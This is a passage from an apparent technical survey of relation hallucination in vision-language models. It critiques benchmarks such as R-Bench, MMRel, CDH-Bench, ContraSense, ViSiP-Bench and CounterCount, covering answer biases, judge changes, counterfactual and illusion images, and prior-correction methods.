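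Other users of R-Bench have not always balanced it, so their scores need careful interpretation. In *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), the DeepSeek model Janus scored 64.66% on 3,466 R-Bench questions, and exactly the same when the pictures were rotated 90 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise. Janus probably gave the same answer to every question, since a constant "yes" would score about 65%. The other models in that comparison should therefore be judged against 65% rather than 50%.

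An unbalanced set can also make a method look better than it is. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, made LLaVA-1.5-7B give more weight to the parts of an image that matter for an action. Its accuracy on R-Bench's instance-level action questions rose from 62.9% to 74.5%, and its F1 from 73.5% to 85.0%. Those two measures are enough to work out the share of all answers that were a correct "yes":

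TP share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Correct "yes" answers made up 51% of all answers before the change and 72% after it. Subtracting these shares from the accuracy gives the share of correct "no" answers, which fell from about 12% to about 2%. The model gained accuracy by saying "yes" more often, and it became worse at rejecting false relationships.

### The 2024 scores, and the comparison with objects

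Wu and colleagues tested four models from 2023. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published scores, show roughly how often each model answered "yes" when the right answer was "no".

| Model | Objects | Relationships, image level | Relationships, boxes | Relationships, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3% (41%) | 71.2% (55%) | 53.2% (89%) | 53.4% (88%) |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8% (39%) | 69.3% (58%) | 52.0% (83%) | 55.6% (72%) |
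| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.1% (38%) | 73.7% (45%) | 53.9% (78%) | 55.8% (70%) |
| Qwen-VL | 86.6% (6%) | 79.2% (27%) | 58.8% (71%) | 59.8% (54%) |

Every model did worse on relationships than on objects, by 3.5 to 9.5 points at image level. The object scores come from applying POPE to nocaps, with two object questions for each relationship question, and are averaged over POPE's three ways of choosing absent objects. Part of the gap may come from easier false objects, since objects chosen at random are easy to reject, whereas R-Bench's false relationships are mostly near misses. Comparing the relationships with only the hardest object questions would have been fairer.

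Qin and colleagues ruled out another possible cause, differences between the pictures, by asking an object question and an action question about each of 1,500 pictures chosen from R-Bench. Four models answered more than 90% of the object questions correctly but scored about 15 percentage points lower on the action questions. However, the false objects may again have been easier to reject than the false actions, which would also produce a gap.

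### Do the boxes make the questions harder?

To write the instance-level questions, Wu and colleagues used one program to find the objects mentioned in the captions and another to trace their outlines. They marked the subject with a red box or mask and the object with a green one, and mentioned the colours in the question. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 92% of the questions with boxes, and its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing.

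In one example, a horse is pulling a man in a cart. LLaVA correctly said that the man was sitting in a cart or buggy, not riding on top of the horse. When boxes were added around the man and the horse, and the question mentioned the boxes, it said he was riding on top of the horse. The boxed question still names the man and the horse, so a model that ignored the boxes could have repeated its first answer.

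LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.3% on image-level questions about the same pictures used for the instance-level ones, so harder pictures do not explain the drop. Trouble finding the marked object is not a good explanation either. In a separate check, LLaVA-1.5 correctly named the object in 71% of boxes and 83% of masks, even though the scoring counted synonyms such as "bicycle" for "bike" as errors. If finding the object were the main obstacle, masks should have improved accuracy on relationship questions, but it was 53% with both boxes and masks.

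That leaves the marks themselves and the longer wording. Swapping red and green, or using gold and pink instead, moved each model's accuracy by less than a point, but a colour change can do little to the accuracy of a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about which marked point is nearer the camera and which points in two pictures correspond. Changing the style of the markers moved accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions and changed how the models ranked. The size of the marker and the position of its label generally mattered more than its colour or shape. In the experiments in *R-CoV* (2026), a method for checking whether objects that a model mentions are really there, drawing a thin red box on the picture improved the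 checks.

Neither paper tested relationships, and R-Bench changes the picture and the wording at once. A tester could separate the effects of the two changes by asking the horse question three times: with the plain picture, with the boxed picture and the original wording, and with the boxed picture and wording that mentions the boxes. Until someone has done this on a large scale, the instance-level scores are poor evidence of co-occurrence errors. Boxes are worth the risk when the question would be ambiguous without them, such as when a picture contains two men and one horse.

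### Choosing the false relationship

The easiest way to make a false relationship is to replace a word at random or reverse the triplet. Reversing "The horse is eating the grass", for example, gives "The grass is eating the horse". In the odds account, the prior for such a claim is so low that the model will answer "no" whatever the image evidence is. A correct answer is therefore not evidence of how the model reads the picture. The claim also lacks a familiar pairing that could mislead the model.

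*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a test can be passed without the picture. The benchmarks it examined ask a model to choose between a true caption and a false one generated by simple rules. It tested two programs that receive only the captions, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, picking the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

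Their remedy has three stages. ChatGPT writes false captions that are fluent and make sense. People then remove any that happen to be true, as when "girl" replaces "child" and the child is a girl. Finally, the researchers balance what is left. For each pair of captions they compute two gaps:

gap = score of the true caption − score of the false caption

The plausibility program gives one gap and the grammar program gives the other, so each pair becomes a point on a square grid centred on zero. Each cell is matched with the opposite cell, where both gaps have the reverse sign, and pairs are discarded at random from the fuller cell until both cells hold the same number. A program that always picks the more plausible caption is then right only half the time.

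A balanced set of this kind can also test for co-occurrence errors. The false caption sounds more plausible than the true one in some pairs and less plausible in others, and a model that depends on its expectations will make more errors in the first group. Plausibility is not the same as frequency, so a tester who wants to measure the effect of pairings in training data should compute the gaps from caption counts, using the conditional probabilities or PMI described earlier.

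### MMRel

*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with plausible false relationships. It has about 15,000 yes/no questions and 7,500 open-ended ones, covering spatial relations (a dog is left of a cat), actions (a boy eats a burger) and comparisons (an apple is smaller than a watermelon). About 68% of the material uses real photographs, and the rest uses generated images.

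MMRel's photographs come from Visual Genome, so the benchmark lacks the protection against overlap that R-Bench gets from nocaps. GPT-4V relabelled the actions, and people corrected its labels. Nie and colleagues left out crowded pictures, those with more than ten objects that each fill less than a twentieth of the frame.

For actions, GPT-3.5 proposed a false relation that would be normal for the two objects, such as "man bakes cake" for a picture of a man eating cake. People then checked the result, which matters because a plausible action can easily be true. For example, a man holding a plate of cake may also be eating it. For spatial relations and comparisons, Nie and colleagues reversed the order of the objects.

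These results are for real photographs, where the right answer to half the questions is "yes". GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Spatial | Action | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 54.1% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| MiniCPM-V | 52.9% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 79.7% | 94.8% |

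Only the action column is good evidence of co-occurrence errors. GPT-4o said yes to 98% of the true spatial relationships and, by calculation, about 80% of the false ones. But a false spatial relationship is usually the true one reversed, and captions give little reason to expect a dog on the left of a cat rather than on the right. When both versions are equally familiar, co-occurrence can't explain the error, but a yes bias or an inability to tell left from right could.

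The comparisons have the opposite weakness. The claim that a watermelon is smaller than an apple can be rejected without the picture, so common sense may account for much of GPT-4o's 95% score. Its score fell to 71% on generated images, where sizes may be less predictable.

GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 39% of the false action relationships. Those errors could come from co-occurrence, but Nie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for plausible relations, not frequent ones. Baking may well be rarer than eating in captions about men and cakes. To find out whether frequency matters, a tester would have to count how often the true and false relations appear in a set of captions and compare the error rates.

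### Scores of later models

The table gives image-level R-Bench and MMRel scores for five models released in 2025. The scores for the two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, are baselines from *ChainMPQ*. Shin and colleagues tested the three proprietary models on their own selections from each benchmark, so the two groups of scores are not directly comparable.

| Model | R-Bench | MMRel |
|---|---|---|
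| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% | 64.0% |

The open models have improved at rejecting false relationships. Assuming their R-Bench questions were balanced in the usual way, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answered "yes" to about 28% of the questions about false relationships and InternVL3.5 to about 23%, compared with 55% for LLaVA-1.5.

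Proprietary models score surprisingly low on R-Bench. Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024 with 11 billion parameters, scored 81.2% in the same study, slightly more than GPT-5.1. The two models are probably not equally good at reading relationships. Wrong labels may have lowered the scores, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some noise survived their filtering. The excess of "yes" questions may also have lowered them, because it penalises cautious models. R-Bench may therefore no longer separate strong models from weaker ones.

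Claude Sonnet 4.5's 64% on MMRel is hard to interpret because Shin and colleagues do not give separate figures for true and false relationships.

*KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and reported true and false cases separately. It uses 1,800 pictures, each with two multiple-choice questions about a relationship. One question is about a relationship that is in the picture, and the other contains a false premise, such as an action that nobody in the picture is performing.

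| Model | Released | True relationship | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 89.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 86.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 84.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2025 | 82.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 82.9% | 73.9% |

All five models did worse when the question assumed something false, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor GPT-5.2. False relationships were still a problem for models of mid-2026. But this drop does not measure co-occurrence errors specifically, because a false premise also pressures a model to go along with the question, and the false relationships in *KnowHal* do not vary systematically in frequency.

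### Scoring free answers

A yes/no question puts the false relationship into the model's input. A model might wrongly agree that a man is riding his bike but never say so when describing the picture. The alternative is to let the model answer freely and check the relationships it mentions.

Tri-HE, the benchmark that Wu, Chung and colleagues built on their triplet definitions, has 1,226 questions about 300 photographs. The questions require some inference, such as what season people's clothes suggest. GPT-4 turns each answer into triplets. It then checks whether each triplet follows from a list of the objects and relations in the photograph, without access to the photograph itself. If a triplet does not follow, GPT-4 labels the error as an object error or a relation error.

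The benchmark scores each answer by the fraction of its triplets that are hallucinated, then averages these scores over the questions, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Suppose one answer contains five triplets, one of them hallucinated, and another contains only one triplet, which is hallucinated. Their scores are 20% and 100%, and the average is 60%, although only two of the six triplets are hallucinated.

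Five of the seven open models in the main comparison made more relation errors than object errors. LLaVA-1.5's error rates were 22.0% for relations and 18.6% for objects. Two later models appear to reverse this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rates were 11.8% for relations and 26.2% for objects, and InternVL2.5-8B's were 12.2% and 17.2%.

But the researchers had also changed the judge from GPT-4 to Llama 3.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-4 they were using. Both judges scored one older model, InternLM-XComposer2. With the new judge, its relation errors fell from 20.6% to 12.5%, while its object errors rose slightly, from 18.3% to 19.3%. Changing the judge was enough to make relation errors less common than object errors, so the later figures are not evidence that newer models are better at relationships than at objects.

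The correlation between GPT-4's judgments and human ratings also varied, from 0.43 for MiniGPT-4's answers to 0.81 for LLaVA's, on answers about 20 pictures. GPT-4 is instructed to treat objects of the same kind as equal, with "woman" and "man" as an example. So if a woman is riding a horse and a man is standing beside it, GPT-4 would probably accept the claim that the man is riding. It can also be too strict, because it may count a true relationship as a hallucination if that relationship is missing from the list.

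The larger problem for a co-occurrence test is that the tester doesn't control which relationships the model describes. The model can avoid errors by mentioning only high-confidence relationships, and no two models produce the same set of triplets. The tester therefore cannot compare a frequent false relationship with a rare one in the same picture. Yes/no questions allow that comparison, but they miss every false relationship the tester did not think of, and a model's bias toward answering "yes" inflates the measured error rates.

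Having another model grade whole free answers does not solve the problem. When GPT-4o graded open-ended answers about actions in MMRel's photographs out of ten, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL averaged 5.28, 5.26 and 5.28, although their yes/no accuracies on actions ranged from 65% to 70%. Free answers are probably best used to find the false relationships a model generates on its own, so that a tester can write yes/no questions about them.

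### A worked item

Take a photograph of a man walking along a path with his hands on the handlebars of a bike, both wheels on the ground. In the invented counts used earlier, riding accounted for 80% of the pictures of a man with a bike, pushing for 5%, and carrying for none. The tester first checks that the model recognises the man and the bike, then asks three questions in separate conversations:

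- Is the man riding the bike? (false and frequent)
- Is the man carrying the bike? (false and rare)
- Is the man pushing the bike? (true)

Carrying is a deliberate choice because a man who carries a bike is on foot with his hands on it, so the scene looks more like carrying than riding. If the model accepts riding and rejects carrying, visual similarity is a poor explanation for the error.

| Riding? | Carrying? | Pushing? | Likeliest explanation |
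|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The model has read the relationship correctly |
| Yes | No | Yes | A co-occurrence error: it recognises the pushing but also accepts the frequent relation |
| Yes | No | No | A co-occurrence error that has displaced the true relation, or a misreading of where the man is |
| No | Yes | Yes | A misreading of the image, since carrying is rare but looks similar |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A yes bias, or an inability to tell the relations apart |
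| No | No | No | A tendency to say "no", or a failure to read the relation at all |

In the two remaining combinations, the model accepts carrying and rejects pushing, which suggests that it has misread what the man is doing with his hands.

Even the answers "yes, no, yes" don't show whether the bike leads the model to accept "riding" or the model accepts that word more readily in general. A second photograph, of a man pushing a shopping cart, can help distinguish the two, because riding accounts for only 5% of the invented pictures with a cart. If the model also accepts that this man is riding the cart, the pairing of riding with bikes is not the cause. If it rejects riding for the cart but accepts it for the bike, across many such pairs of pictures, the pairing is the better explanation.

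## Building images that contradict common sense

The photograph of a man pushing his bike is an ordinary picture, and only the riding relationship in the question is false. A test for counterfactual hallucinations needs a picture that itself contradicts common sense, such as a horse sitting on a man's back. When a model answers that the man is riding the horse, common sense is a good explanation only if that answer was already likely before the model processed the picture, the picture clearly shows something else, and the wording of the question favored neither answer.

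### Expectation, exception and question

Testers usually decide for themselves what counts as common sense, but models differ in their default answers. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that six models gave without a picture and found less than 80% agreement. They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks correctly without the picture. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, but in other cases the supposed exception was already the model's default answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, favoured pink as the colour of a dolphin, so a picture of a pink dolphin can't show whether that model puts common sense before the image. A few questions had no firm default answer, such as the colour of the inside of a dragon fruit, which can be red or white.

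The exception also has to be obvious, and the simplest check is to show people the picture. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people about each of their pictures of animals and objects with the wrong number of parts. The majority answer was right for 97.5% of the pictures, so unclear images can explain very few of the models' errors.

Wording is harder to get right. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) sets unusually strict rules for writing such items. It bans words such as "surprisingly" and "despite" from the description of the scene, along with any mention of what is normal. The question must not hint that anything is odd. Its four options are what the picture shows, what common sense suggests, and two plausible alternatives.

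*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did not always follow such a rule. It pairs each exception with an ordinary version of the same scene and uses the same question for both. One multiple-choice question is "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" This wording prompts the model to look for something odd in the picture of a hand with six fingers. The same wording is misleading when the picture shows ordinary hands, since nothing is unusual and the "correct" answer is that both hands have five fingers.

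For relationships, a tester can ask about both directions. When the picture shows the horse on the man's back, the right answer to "Is the man riding the horse?" is "no", and the right answer to "Is the horse riding the man?" is "yes". A model that follows common sense gets both wrong, while a model with a yes bias gets only the first wrong. The reversed triplet (horse, riding, man) is true of this picture, whereas the reversed triplets in tests on ordinary pictures are false.

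### Where to get the pictures

| Source | Realism | Control | Main cost | Risk that the picture does not match its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found online | Mixed, since many odd pictures are staged or altered | Low | Searching | Low if a person picks each one |
| Generated from text | Mixed | High over the subject, lower over details | Checking and discarding | High |
| Edited from a photograph | High, except near the edit | High, and the original serves as the ordinary version | Editing and checking | Moderate |
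| Rare but real photographs | High | Low | Searching | Low, if the exception is visible without a caption |

Wu and colleagues found their pictures online, which is practical for 20 pictures but not for thousands. A striking picture may also have circulated widely with a caption that describes what is unusual about it, and a model may have trained on the picture and the caption.

Pictures are easy to generate, but image generators have also learned from ordinary scenes and tend to draw the normal version. To counteract this, Chen and colleagues wrote prompts for CDH-Bench that gave the exact number of parts, listed them from left to right and stated where each one was. People then confirmed that the unusual detail was clear and central in the picture, and that the matching ordinary picture had nothing odd in it.

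Editing an image keeps the rest of the scene fixed, which makes a model's error easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues built most of their benchmark of about 4,700 pictures by erasing, moving, adding or replacing objects and by altering attributes. Editing works well for removing a wheel or turning a banana blue, but less well for changing relationships, because swapping a horse and its rider means redrawing both bodies and the contact between them. This may be one reason why counterfactual benchmarks have many odd colours and counts but few odd relationships.

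### ContraSense

Lin, Su and colleagues published ContraSense, the largest recent set of generated exceptions, in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026). They used GPT-4.1 to generate scenes that break common sense in at least one of five ways. When GPT-4.1 chose both objects in a scene, it often chose the same few, so the researchers drew one of the two at random from a list of 240. GPT-4.1 also wrote a caption and six multiple-choice questions for each scene, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev made an image from the caption.

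Five people then compared the pictures with the text. They removed pictures that did not match their captions or in which the relevant object was small or peripheral. They also corrected questions that contained their own answers, such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?"

The paper reports that this reduced 18,000 candidates to 4,698. It sometimes describes those 4,698 items as images, but they are almost certainly questions, because every model's main score is a multiple of 1/783, and 783 pictures with six questions each make 4,698 questions. If the 18,000 candidates were pictures, as the paper states, only about 4% of the pictures survived. If they were questions too, there were 3,000 pictures and 26% survived. Anyone budgeting for a similar set should allow for the 4% rate.

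The six questions cover an object's category, its colour, the number of objects, whether an object is counterintuitive, the spatial relation between the two objects, and which description fits the odd scene. Each has five options. In the main score, a model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six correctly. GPT-4.1 did best of the models on this score, with 60.0% on ContraSense and 86.1% on a set of ordinary pictures made with similar prompts. People scored 96.0% on ContraSense. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.0%, slightly above GPT-4o, and the three weakest models scored between 35% and 38%.

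| Violation | Example | What is odd | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A boat in a bathroom | An object's relation to its surroundings | 62.3% |
| Attribute | A black banana | A property of one object | 58.9% |
| Size or proportion | A cat towering over buildings | The relative size of two things | 62.2% |
| Physical impossibility | A glass of water floating in mid-air | The lack of support | 61.6% |
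| Function or state | A burning ice cube | The state or use of an object | 45.5% |

Six of the eight models scored lowest on function and state violations, while DeepSeek-VL and Llama 3.2 scored lower on size violations. The function and state scores are based on only 110 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some of these violations concern relationships, but the scores in the table do not measure how well a model recognises them. A model that recognises that the boat is in the bathroom still fails the picture if it gets the boat's colour wrong. Only one question in six is about a relation, and that relation may be normal, while the oddity is elsewhere in the scene.

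Lin and colleagues come closer to testing relationships in their supplement, where they hand-picked questions whose answers themselves break common sense. The scores are consistent with a set of 711 questions, 105 of them about relations. GPT-4.1 answered 45.7% of the relation questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 30.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 60.0%. Guessing would give 20%. With so few questions, chance alone could move each score by nearly 10 points either way. There are no scores for relation questions about ordinary pictures, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from contradicting common sense and how much from reading spatial relations, which models also do poorly in ordinary scenes.

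The 26-point gap between GPT-4.1's two main scores has a related problem. The ordinary pictures have nothing odd to ask about, so the researchers replaced the questions about oddity with questions about function. Models answered these correctly more than 95% of the time on average, even when shown noise instead of the picture. Some of the gap therefore comes from these easier questions rather than from the pictures. The two sets of pictures also show different scenes, so they are matched only in style and format.

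Scoring introduces more noise. The program recorded option A when it found no option letter in an answer. It looked for a letter with no other letters next to it, so an answer beginning "A tiger" would apparently also count as option A. Lin and colleagues report that most models choose A too often and avoid the last option, but the program may account for some of the excess A answers. Counting unreadable answers separately would be safer.

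The eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, which is old for a benchmark from November 2026. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and answered them better than any other model. It may have had an advantage because it had produced the wording and answers itself.

### Rare but real scenes

A model that refuses to report a burning ice cube might be reasoning sensibly that the picture is misleading, since a burning ice cube can't exist. Ma and colleagues wanted exceptions that do occur, such as a square watermelon. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to list 1,200 common expectations and three real exceptions to each. They then searched the web for photographs of the exceptions and used generated pictures where photographs were missing. The resulting benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 questions.

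The name "rare but real" suits the scenes but not all the pictures, since some of the generated ones are in the style of anime, oil painting or science fiction. One shows a boy cracking a walnut with his smartphone under neon lights. The published scores do not separate photographs from generated pictures, so they can't show whether models do better with photographs.

The annotation rules are worth copying. The annotator finds the odd element and writes a neutrally worded question that names the exact part, such as "the flesh of the watermelon" rather than "the watermelon". Each question has four options, none of which can be ruled out without looking at the image. Two people review each item independently, and a third settles disagreements.

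Each model answers every question twice, first without the picture and then with it. Items that the model answers correctly without the picture are dropped for that model, since its expectation does not conflict with the image. The remaining items give the prior adherence rate:

adherence rate = items where the picture leaves the wrong answer unchanged / items answered wrongly without the picture

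| Model | Adherence rate | Accuracy on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.1% | 25.4% |

GPT-5.5's repeat rate has to be read alongside its 70% accuracy, because a model that picked one of the four options at random would repeat its earlier answer at a similar rate, 25%. About 86% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers were the ones it had given without the picture, compared with the 33% or so expected if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

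In Ma and colleagues' tests, larger models mostly made fewer errors caused by their expectations, although the researchers concluded that larger models were no better at avoiding them. The rate of these errors fell from 51.5% to 30.0% as InternVL3.5 grew from 2 to 38 billion parameters, and from 63.2% to 37.0% across the sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

The benchmark's six categories cover physical properties, time and space, science and mathematics, customs, psychology, and function, but none is for relationships. The highest rates were in science and mathematics, where one picture shows a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Most models reported 114. The category rates are only a rough guide because they do not fit the overall rates. GPT-5.5's six category rates average 19%, but its overall rate is 26%, and no set of category sizes would make the category and overall rates agree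 for every model.

### Teaching a model about exceptions

Ma and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors with a training method called MAPS. They first find expectations to which the model being trained assigns a probability above 90%. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 writes 20 sentences describing true exceptions. They then train the original model on these sentences, without any pictures.

This lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's adherence rate from 42.7% to 35.1% and raised its accuracy from 51.3% to 59.0%. The rates of six other models fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed. A competing method, which penalises answers that are likely without an image, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate further, to 32.1%, but cut its score on the reasoning benchmark MMMU-Pro from 55.9% to 41.9%.

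Training on text alone can reduce errors about pictures, which is good evidence that the expectations are partly in the language model. It is weaker evidence that the trained model uses the picture more. The right answer on ViSiP-Bench is always the exception, so a model that had only become more likely to choose unusual options would also improve. The number of questions the model could answer without the picture rose only from 147 to 154, which counts against that explanation, but testing it on ordinary versions of the same scenes would have been a better check.

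Prompting had mixed results. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its adherence rate rose to 47.7%. In CDH-Bench, by contrast, the version of the same model trained to reason before answering got 51.5% of the exceptions right, compared with 43.5% for the standard version. Telling a standard model to reason may have different effects from training a model to reason, so testers should at least report which they used.

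### Missing wheels and extra legs

CounterCount deals with wrong counts of parts, the kind of error in Wu and colleagues' motorcycle example. Alzahrani and colleagues generated ordinary pictures of 379 subjects and used the same image model to add or remove parts, which gave 554 pairs. A person checked every pair, and the researchers regenerated those that failed. They left out yes/no questions to avoid a bias toward answering yes.

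The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. The models ran without extended reasoning. Turning it on for four of them added 3.8 points on average.

The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. This fits the common-sense account, since poor counting would scatter the errors more widely. Poor counting still plays some part, because accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

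Removing a part misled models more often than adding one. Models gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of pictures with missing parts and for 22% to 36% of those with extra parts. The one-wheeled motorcycle is therefore in the harder group. Anyone comparing two counterfactual sets should check that they have similar shares of pictures with missing parts.

The researchers also tested where the expectation comes from. Replacing the subject's name with a general word, so that "this parrot" became "this animal", made almost no difference, apparently because the model recognised the parrot in the picture and assumed it had the usual number of legs. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which fits this explanation, although the blur may also have helped by showing the model where to look. Warning that some images were altered also raised accuracy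 by 4.3 points, but still left models far behind people.

CounterCount is strong evidence about part counts, but not about relationships such as a horse riding a man.

### Exceptions that are relationships

There is much less data on relationships themselves. Nie and colleagues hand-picked 710 question-answer pairs with highly unusual relations from MMRel, covering every type of relation and image in it. Of these sets, this adversarial subset comes closest to testing counterfactual relationship hallucination. Its questions leave out attributes such as colour so that attributes can't cause the errors.

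The published results cover only LLaVA-1.5. It scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, and wrongly answered "yes" to 255 questions. The other published figures imply that it rejected about a third of the false relationships. After training on about 11,000 other MMRel questions mixed with general instruction data, it scored 67.5% and rejected about 56% of them.

Neither result shows much about common sense. LLaVA-1.5 also scored close to chance on MMRel's ordinary spatial questions, so the unusual relations may not have caused its failures. Separate scores for spatial relations and actions would help, but there are none. The improvement after training may also be inflated, because some of the adversarial questions about generated pictures may have been in the training data. The training and test sets together contain all of MMRel's yes/no questions about generated pictures, so these adversarial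 questions must be in one set or the other.

Later work has not filled the gap with newer models either. In 2026, Qin and colleagues used MMRel to test LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and two other models of that generation.

CDH-Bench has fewer relationship items but better controls, and it tests more recent models. A third of its 300 pairs show relational exceptions, such as mice hunting cats or a whale in a small fish tank. The table gives averages for eight models, calculated from the published scores.

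| Category | Yes/no, exception | Yes/no, ordinary | Multiple choice, exception | Multiple choice, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 75% | 95% | 74% | 95% |
| Attributes | 72% | 86% | 65% | 94% |
| Counts | 79% | 94% | 62% | 88% |

Models scored about 20 points lower on exceptional relationships than on ordinary ones in both formats. With multiple choice, though, relationships were the easiest of the three kinds of exception. A benchmark of mostly unusual colours and counts could therefore overstate how often common sense leads a model to misreport a relationship.

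The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82% of the relational exceptions right with multiple-choice questions and 90% with yes/no questions. GPT-5.4 got 71% and 62%. When models chose a wrong option for a relational exception, they chose the common-sense one 76% of the time on average. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, that figure would be 33%.

The yes/no questions take the form "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so in the published examples the right answer is "no" for every exception and "yes" for every ordinary picture. A bias toward answering "yes" would therefore produce the same gap in scores between ordinary pictures and exceptions as reliance on common sense. Multiple choice avoids that problem, but some of those questions ask what is unusual. The relational category is broad enough to include upside-down houses, which have an odd orientation but no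 second object. With 100 pairs, a score of 71% could be off by about 9 points either way.

*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the view that expectations cause many of these errors. It used Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B to score the answer options for CDH-Bench with and without the picture. When a model was wrong about an exception, it had usually chosen the option it preferred without the picture, and this pattern was especially clear for counts and relationships.

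They then corrected each option's score:

corrected score = score with the picture − λ × score without it

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so this divides out some of the prior in the odds account, by an amount that λ sets. Using the same λ for every question can make correct answers about ordinary pictures wrong, because the prior is helpful there. The researchers trained a small function to choose λ for each question, and changed an answer only when the corrected scores clearly favoured another. On multiple-choice questions about 230 exceptions, this fixed 21 of Qwen3-VL's wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, while accuracy on the ordinary pictures hardly changed. In the cases it fixed, the model had probably detected the exception in the picture but gave too much weight to the prior.

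Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, both available by March 2026, are the newest Google and OpenAI models with relationship scores in any of these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 appears only in ViSiP-Bench, which has no relationship category, and Claude Sonnet 5 appears only in CounterCount, which tests part counts. None of the benchmarks covers the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how often those models misreport an exceptional relationship.

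## Building images whose appearance misleads about the scene

A counterfactual picture clearly shows something unusual, so a model that reads the picture well and relies on it will answer correctly. In an illusion picture, the flat image itself suggests the wrong answer. Errors on illusion pictures are hard to interpret because the model may have been misled by the image or may be repeating what it learned about a famous illusion.

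### Aligned photographs and classic drawings

Two men seem to be holding hands in Wu and colleagues' picture because separate things happen to line up. Photographers also create such alignments on purpose. *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes forced perspective, in which an unusual camera angle makes something look larger, smaller, nearer or farther than it is, as when tourists appear to hold monuments in their hands. It also includes a computer-generated picture of two tables that are far apart but look stacked. People see a stack because they assume that both tables are ordinary in size, so expectation contributes to human illusions too.

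Most later benchmarks use classic drawings instead. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the Ebbinghaus figure, two equal discs look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. The survey *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these effects to the rules people use to judge depth. In the Ponzo figure, for example, two equal bars look unequal because they lie between converging lines, which normally indicate distance.

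A model's scores on such drawings are weak evidence of how well it will handle aligned photographs. A program that measured lengths in pixels would get the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures right, because the correct answers describe the flat image. The correct answers for the photographs describe the scene, so the same program would fail on the two men, whose hands meet only in the image. The drawings are also famous, so the model's training data probably includes many explanations of them. The same method can also be used for photographs, with versions that include or omit the misleading feature and questions that distinguish how things look from how they are.

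### Does nearness in the picture pass for contact?

A model could learn the hand-holding error from ordinary photographs. Things that appear to touch in a photograph usually do touch, and captions seldom mention that two things are not touching, so the model could come to treat nearness in the image as a sign of contact or interaction. This is only a hypothesis, but it predicts that models will do worse when distance in the image is a poor guide to distance in the scene.

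Dan (2026) tested several shortcuts of this kind in *CueClash*. One was to assume that two objects touch if their outlines come within three pixels of each other. In computer-generated scenes with randomly placed objects, the shortcuts for four relations, including touching, agreed with the true layout for 82% to 99% of statements.

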